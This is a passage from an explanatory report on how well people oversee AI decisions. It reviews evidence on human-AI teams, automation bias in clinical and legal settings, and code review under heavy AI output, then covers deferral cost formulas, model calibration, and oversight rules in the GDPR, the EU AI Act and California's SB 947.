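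| the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the same, in tasks with set options to choose from | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| the same, in tasks that create something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| the same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| the same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. Combining them led to a loss in decision tasks and a gain in creative tasks. The difference between the two kinds of task is significant, but the gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In a decision task, both usually produce a complete answer, and the person has to choose between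 them.

People seem to choose well when they know the subject. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system with 73% accuracy helped people with two tasks. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and with the system they reached 90%. By the formula above, they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely above chance. With the system they reached 69%, 4 points below the system alone. If they corrected a third of its mistakes, they must have changed about 18% of its right answers to wrong ones.

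Comparing the team with the better of the person and the system is a little unfair to the team, because the researchers pick the better one after seeing the results. Suppose the person and the system are equally good, and each one's score has a standard error of 5 points. The higher of the two scores will on average be about 3 points too high, so a team exactly as good as both would appear worse. An organisation also may not know in advance which of the two is better at its own task.

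Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone ($g$ = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison. Teams did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over people alone. These patterns don't establish what caused the gains, since experiments with explanations may differ in other ways.

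For this second analysis, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of its results are probably for models that developers have since replaced.

### Doctors and patients with a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors with diagnosis. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of the doctors could use the model in addition to their usual reference sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage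 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

The doctors therefore had access to better answers than their own and made little use of them. However, the cases were short texts in which someone had already selected the relevant facts, which suits a model, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 would beat doctors who had to question and examine a patient. Later trials have been somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI.

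Members of the public have a harder task, because they also have to describe their own symptoms. In a 2026 paper, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them whether and where to seek care, using either a language model or their usual sources. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary on the paper, Ranji reports that the model diagnosed and advised accurately when given the scenario directly, but much less accurately when participants supplied the information. Some participants left out important details or misread the model's first reply, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single word or responded differently to similar symptoms.

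In these conversations, many of the errors happened before there was a final answer to check. Most patients also didn't know enough to check the answer, which was why they were asking. Ranji describes another 2026 study, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which ChatGPT Health recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies that needed immediate treatment. A doctor might recognize such advice as dangerous, but a patient with severe stomach pain has little reason to doubt it. Both studies used invented scenarios, so they can't show what people do when they are actually ill and can go back to the model as symptoms change.

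### When researchers plant the mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and it affected medicine long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites research on software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the software's false diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, and in 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

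Researchers can measure the bias by planting mistakes and counting how many people accept them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
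|---|---|---|
| little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. The suggestions were attributed to an AI product that didn't exist. They were all correct at first and then wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than the error rate in any clinic.

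A trial in Pakistan tested the same reaction to a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that it ran from June to August 2025 and that using the model was voluntary. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* says the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. One group saw advice without errors, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's advice, in three of the six cases according to the newsletter AI-Rx. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model.

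Despite their training and their freedom to ignore the model, the doctors who received faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. AI-Rx reports a 14-point reduction, which may be a statistically adjusted figure, since the two averages are 11.6 points apart. If the faulty advice didn't affect scores on the three unaltered cases, the doctors who received it must have scored about 23 points lower than the others on the remaining three.

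AI-Rx attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but the trial can't show this because both groups had access to GPT-4o. The trial compared right advice with wrong advice, and doctors without any AI might have scored lower than either group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a different, simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. How much harm wrong advice causes in practice depends on how often it occurs, and the researchers in the GPT-4o trial chose the rate of three cases in six.

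Experts sometimes catch a model's mistakes. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomized trial in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained a clinically significant hallucination, such as a feature that wasn't in the report of a heart scan. They usually noticed these hallucinations, and working with AMIE led to fewer errors overall. Such hallucinations are easier to catch than a plausible but wrong interpretation of a correct record, because a doctor can check them against the record.

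### Misjudging how much an answer is worth

People can misuse a model in ways other than accepting wrong advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI image classifier, which is not a language model. The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, although the radiologists did benefit from the patient's history.

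The researchers compared the radiologists' judgements with what probability theory recommends and found two errors. The radiologists gave the system's prediction too little weight relative to their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds of pneumonia, then sees a shadow that raises the odds to three to one, and the system also gives odds of three to one. Treating the two as independent gives combined odds of nine to one, or 90%. But if the system's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 75%.

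These errors can partly cancel out, but nobody can rely on that in a particular case. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the system than to have them work on it together, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of one system and on how the experiment presented that system's predictions.

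A language model's explanations don't always help people judge its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) had people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

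Rewording the explanations to express doubt in proportion to the model's internal confidence brought people's estimates closer to the truth and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy depends on the model's confidence, which is unreliable on some tasks. The participants mostly couldn't answer the questions themselves, so the experiment can't show how experts would use explanations in their own field. Experts can check an explanation against what they know, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer.

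### Clinicians decide first, and the model checks

The most encouraging medical results come from a system in which the model checks the clinician's work, rather than the reverse, and the clinician still makes every decision. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o whenever the officer finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the model found no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red message marks a serious problem, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

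*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, over nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. In the main period, from March to mid-April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The researchers calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. By these figures, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

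With the tool alone, treatment errors were only about 4% lower in the first month, a difference that could have been chance. The model also checked the notes of clinicians in the other group but did not show them the results. Clinicians who could see the red warnings left nearly as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians individually and told them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group.

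Penda also revised the design several times. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Clinicians ignored the red warnings when there were too many, so Penda reserved them for the most serious problems.

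With AI Consult, clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, the model interrupts only when it detects a serious problem, and the advice arrives while a change is still easy. The unhelpful designs in the Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment gave people a complete answer that they could simply adopt. No experiment described here compares the two arrangements with the same model and the same patients, so how much each difference contributed is uncertain.

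Also, the study mainly tested whether clinicians correct their own mistakes when the model flags them, and hardly tested whether they catch the model's mistakes. The raters still found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the model's final rating of treatment was green.

Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Because the raters didn't know who had used the tool, such disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record. A warning that led a clinician to write down a temperature they had already taken would have improved the record without improving the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

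A later trial at Penda therefore followed the patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms or an emergency admission. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six family doctors again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better in the AI group.

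The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures. Its estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is still possible. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which makes any benefit hard to measure.

The family doctors also examined 1,000 red warnings from this trial. They considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The family doctors considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Only 82 warnings contained neutral or bad advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned good advice. Too little trust was evidently a bigger problem here than too much. Nobody encouraged the clinicians to act on the warnings, unlike in the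 earlier study.

### Citations that nobody looked up

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The mistake would have been easy to avoid. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had answered yes. Courts in several countries have since found invented citations in other filings.

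Checking whether a decision exists takes a minute in a legal database and requires no judgement, so difficulty can't explain the failure. The lawyers had the expertise and a professional duty to check. Such cases show that people sometimes skip even a simple check when the stakes are high, but not how often. Court records don't show when a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, or when an invented citation goes unnoticed. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI.

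### Reviewing three times as much code

Programmers at software companies submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that programmers should double their output with AI within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, in a period when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

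The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the shares and volumes cover roughly the same periods, the number of pull requests without any human review rose about ninefold (from 11% of the old volume to 32% of one 3.1 times as large). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those carefully and found nothing to say, but the records don't show whether they did.

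The code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would probably show a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss faults that nobody has found yet, failures that customers run into, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. He and colleagues therefore say they can't rule out a decline in quality.

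The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and many new projects. The study had no comparison with a similar company that didn't adopt AI, so it can't show that the extra code caused the whole change in reviewing, especially since managers chose to let software approve some changes automatically. The reviewers' workload also grew with the AI's output, whereas the doctors in the trials had a handful of cases and time to consider them.

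## Should models only suggest, or may they decide?

Managers at the software company dealt with some of the extra code by letting software approve changes automatically. Many people think that software should never have that power over an important decision. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models make mistakes that users can't predict.
2. The reasons a model gives may not reveal its mistake.
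3. A person can check the model's answer.
4. Courts, employers and the public can hold a person responsible for a decision, but not a model.

They conclude that models should only suggest and people should decide.

California state senator Jerry McNerney used a version of this argument to support a law on firing workers. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), he said that AI systems have been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments" and that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". California's AB 1979 applies the same idea to medicine. According to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, it lets AI advise in hospitals and clinics but not replace a licensed professional's judgement. Subbarao Kambhampati's planning method also only lets models propose plans, but an exact checker can replace the person. The fourth premise is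 older than language models. According to a slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training presentation, a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision.

### Do the first three premises hold?

There is good evidence for the first premise, since even the best models get some easy questions wrong. But mistakes cluster in certain kinds of task, so an organisation that tests a model on its own work can predict some of them. People also make unpredictable mistakes, so the premise favours a human decision only if human mistakes are rarer or less harmful.

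The experiments with hints suggest that the second premise holds best for opinions and choices. It matters less for calculations and proofs, which a reader can check step by step. The second premise also weakens the third, because a person who checks an answer only by reading the model's reasons will miss a mistake that those reasons don't show. For the argument to hold, the person has to check the answer without relying on the model's account, for example by looking up a court decision or examining the patient.

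The experiments on human review support the third premise only for some people and some tasks. Where the AI was better than people, adding a person usually made the results worse. Review also takes time, so a bank that has to accept or refuse card payments within seconds can't have a clerk check each one. One interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks over its output.

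Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't show that the mistakes people prevent outweigh the mistakes they introduce and the time they take.

### Who takes the blame?

The fourth premise is true, but people can blame someone who had little chance of preventing the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology's reputation instead of a person.

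One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them overlooks how automation had changed their job, leaving them little practice at flying by hand and then requiring them to take over in an emergency.

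Blame can be hard to divide between the company that runs an automated system and the person who supervises it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

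Holding a reviewer responsible can improve decisions only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to change them. Someone who has to approve 200 decisions an hour has 18 seconds for each. An organisation can also be responsible without a person deciding every case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

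Ben Green (2022) extends the criticism to public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The policies rely on people to provide oversight that, according to the evidence, they mostly can't provide. They also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human overseer instead of fixing or abandoning the system. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

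Robodebt illustrates why Green wants scrutiny of the whole system. An official checking individual files might have stopped some of the false debts, but only abandoning income averaging could have stopped them all. The experiments on oversight that he proposes would take time, and their results may not carry over. In the Nairobi clinics, for example, the same tool had much more effect after managers coached the staff.

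### A rule for handing over a case

Deferral means that a system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, so a model can decide some cases and only make suggestions on others. Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or reject claims. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is right about a particular claim, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision, $r$ the cost of a review, and $q$ the chance that the decision is still wrong after the review. If the model acts alone, the expected cost is $(1-p)L$. With a review, it is $r + qL$. Acting alone is cheaper when

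$$(1-p)L < r + qL, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > 1 - q - \frac{r}{L}.$$

If a wrong decision costs 1,000 dollars, a review costs 20 dollars and 5% of reviewed decisions are wrong, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02, or 93%. At that threshold, both options cost 70 dollars per claim on average. The model should decide the claims it has a more than 93% chance of getting right and send the rest to review.

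The rule treats $q$ as fixed, but a reviewer who sees the model's answer is likely to be influenced by it. Suppose the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the model's wrong answers and spoils a share $f$ of its right ones, as in the formula for human review. Then $q = pf + (1-p)(1-c)$, and acting alone is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c - r/L}{c + f}.$$

If a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong answers and wrongly changes 2% of right ones, the threshold is 93.5%. If the reviewer corrects only 30% and wrongly changes 5%, the threshold falls to 80%. An insurer with poor reviewers should therefore let the model decide more claims alone or, better, improve the review.

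The result also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. Suppose a wrongful dismissal costs the employer 600 dollars and the worker 12,000 dollars, while a review costs 60 dollars and leaves 5% of decisions wrong. An employer that considers only its own loss will let the software decide when confidence is above 85%. Counting both losses raises the threshold to 94.5%.

### Mistakes that can and can't be undone

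Keeping the review cost at 20 dollars and the remaining error rate at 5%, the threshold changes with the cost of a wrong decision as follows:

| Cost of a wrong decision (dollars) | The model should act alone above |
|---|---|
| 20 | any confidence, because review never pays |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 94.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 94.998% |

A mistake costs less if somebody can undo it. Suppose customers notice 90% of wrong decisions and the insurer corrects those for 10 dollars each, while the other 10% still cost 1,000 dollars each. The average cost of a wrong decision is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 dollars, and the threshold drops from 93% to about 77%. A working appeals process can therefore justify more automation, if people notice the mistakes and can prove them.

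The bottom row of the table looks wrong. It implies that a model with a 96% chance of being right should act alone even when a mistake costs a million dollars. The formula gives this answer because it assumes that 5% of reviewed decisions also end in a million-dollar loss. If that were true, the model would be the safer choice.

But a reviewer's two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If the reviewer can only stop an action, for instance the deletion of a database, then stopping a harmless one causes a delay, while letting a harmful one through causes the disaster. Let $K$ be the cost of the delay. Acting alone is then cheaper only when the losses that review would prevent are smaller than the costs it would add:

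$$(1-p)\,c\,L < r + p f K.$$

If a disaster costs $1,000,000, a delay costs $1,000, and a reviewer stops 60% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, the threshold rises to about 99.993%, or fewer than one mistake in 15,000 cases. Showing that a model meets it with 95% confidence would take about 45,000 test cases without a mistake. Even a mediocre reviewer with a veto is therefore usually worth the money for irreversible actions.

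All these formulas compare average losses, so they treat a small chance of killing someone as equivalent to many small losses. An organisation may reasonably reject that equivalence and forbid certain actions however confident the model is.

### The rule needs a trustworthy probability

The insurer has to estimate $p$ for each claim, often from the model's stated confidence, and the estimate can be too high or too low. If the model's stated confidence is 95% on claims where it is right only 80% of the time, the rule lets it act alone at an average cost of 200 dollars per claim, although a review would have cost 70. If its stated confidence is 90% but it is right 99% of the time, the insurer pays 70 dollars for a review to avoid an average cost of 10. The rule therefore requires calibration, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy.

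The model also has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a calibrated model reports 90% confidence on every claim, the insurer has to review them all, at 70 dollars each. Suppose a second calibrated model with the same overall accuracy reports 99% on four-fifths of claims and 54% on the rest. The insurer reviews only the second group, and the average cost per claim falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22 dollars. The real saving would probably be smaller, since claims that are hard for the model may also be hard for the reviewer.

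Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked models how confident they were in their answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. For models such as GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, confidence and accuracy typically differed by more than 70 percentage points. The test exaggerates the models' overconfidence, though, because its designers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Even a generally well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen this way.

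*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models declined to answer when they should, such as when a question lacked essential information or rested on a false assumption. Models with extra training in reasoning were on average 24% worse at this, even in mathematics and science. Carefully written instructions helped but didn't solve the problem.

By mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues had found that newer models were better calibrated but not consistently better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An insurer can therefore rely more on a model's average confidence than on its choice of which claims to hand over.

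An insurer can also estimate $p$ from the model's past accuracy on similar claims, or by asking the model several times and measuring how often its answers agree. Past accuracy is misleading if the claims have changed, and answers can agree because the model repeats the same mistake. The insurer has to check these estimates against cases with known outcomes, especially high-confidence cases, which nobody would otherwise review. To show that answers in the "99%" group are wrong no more than 1% of the time, the insurer would need to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes.

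### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring models encourages overconfidence. Most leading tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who train and choose models for high scores will end up with models that guess.

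Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company's results illustrate the problem. In a post about the paper, OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column, calculated for this report, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
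| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then gains from answering only if

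$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing pays only above 90% confidence. This has the same structure as the deferral rule, with the penalty representing the harm of a mistake.

The paper also argues that some errors arise before anyone scores the model. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn a person's birthday only by seeing it in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will state wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays after its initial training. The model could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

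New scoring rules would remove one reason models guess but wouldn't by themselves enable models to detect their wrong answers. Developers also have a commercial reason not to follow the proposal too far, since customers may prefer a confident assistant to one that often declines to answer.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest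 the decision.

The GDPR therefore sometimes lets software decide first and a person review the decision only when someone objects. This needs little human review and works well when mistakes are easy to notice and undo, but it gives little protection to people who don't realise that a decision was wrong.

A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee sign off on a computer's score. *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. The referring court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise companies could escape the rules by separating the scoring from the decision. It didn't say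 how often a lender must depart from the score for the ruling not to apply. Britain's version of the GDPR addresses the same issue with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while they are in use. These systems include software for hiring staff or assessing credit. Developers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must help them remain aware of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police,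 border and asylum authorities.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, and Green's objection applies to it. Knowing about automation bias doesn't ensure that people resist it, and the doctors in Pakistan followed faulty advice despite 20 hours of training on AI. The requirement that people be able to oversee a system "effectively" could still make a difference if regulators demand evidence that they do.

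These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026 with an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

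California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", is more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets different duties according to how much an employer relies on software when it disciplines or fires someone:

| Reliance on the software | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| sole | not allowed |
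| primary | have a person corroborate the decision, notify the employee in writing, and describe the employee's data on request |
| less than primary | none of these duties |

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The law covers AI and also scores from statistical models, including the kind of formula that often predicts better than experts.

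Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom agreed employers could harm workers with such software but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for even harmless tools. The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees.

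SB 947 doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim that a manager merely consulted the software. The legislators partly anticipated this. Once someone shows in legal proceedings that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small compared with losing a job, though courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

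One weakness of the law is that it lets the reviewer corroborate the software's output with the same data the software used, as well as with personnel files, witness interviews or the employee's work. If a warehouse's scanners wrongly record a worker as idle, a manager who checks the worker's score against the scanner records will find that they match. That match is almost no evidence that the score is right, just as the radiologist's agreement with the software added little when both had seen the same shadow. Talking to the worker's supervisor could reveal that the scanner was broken.
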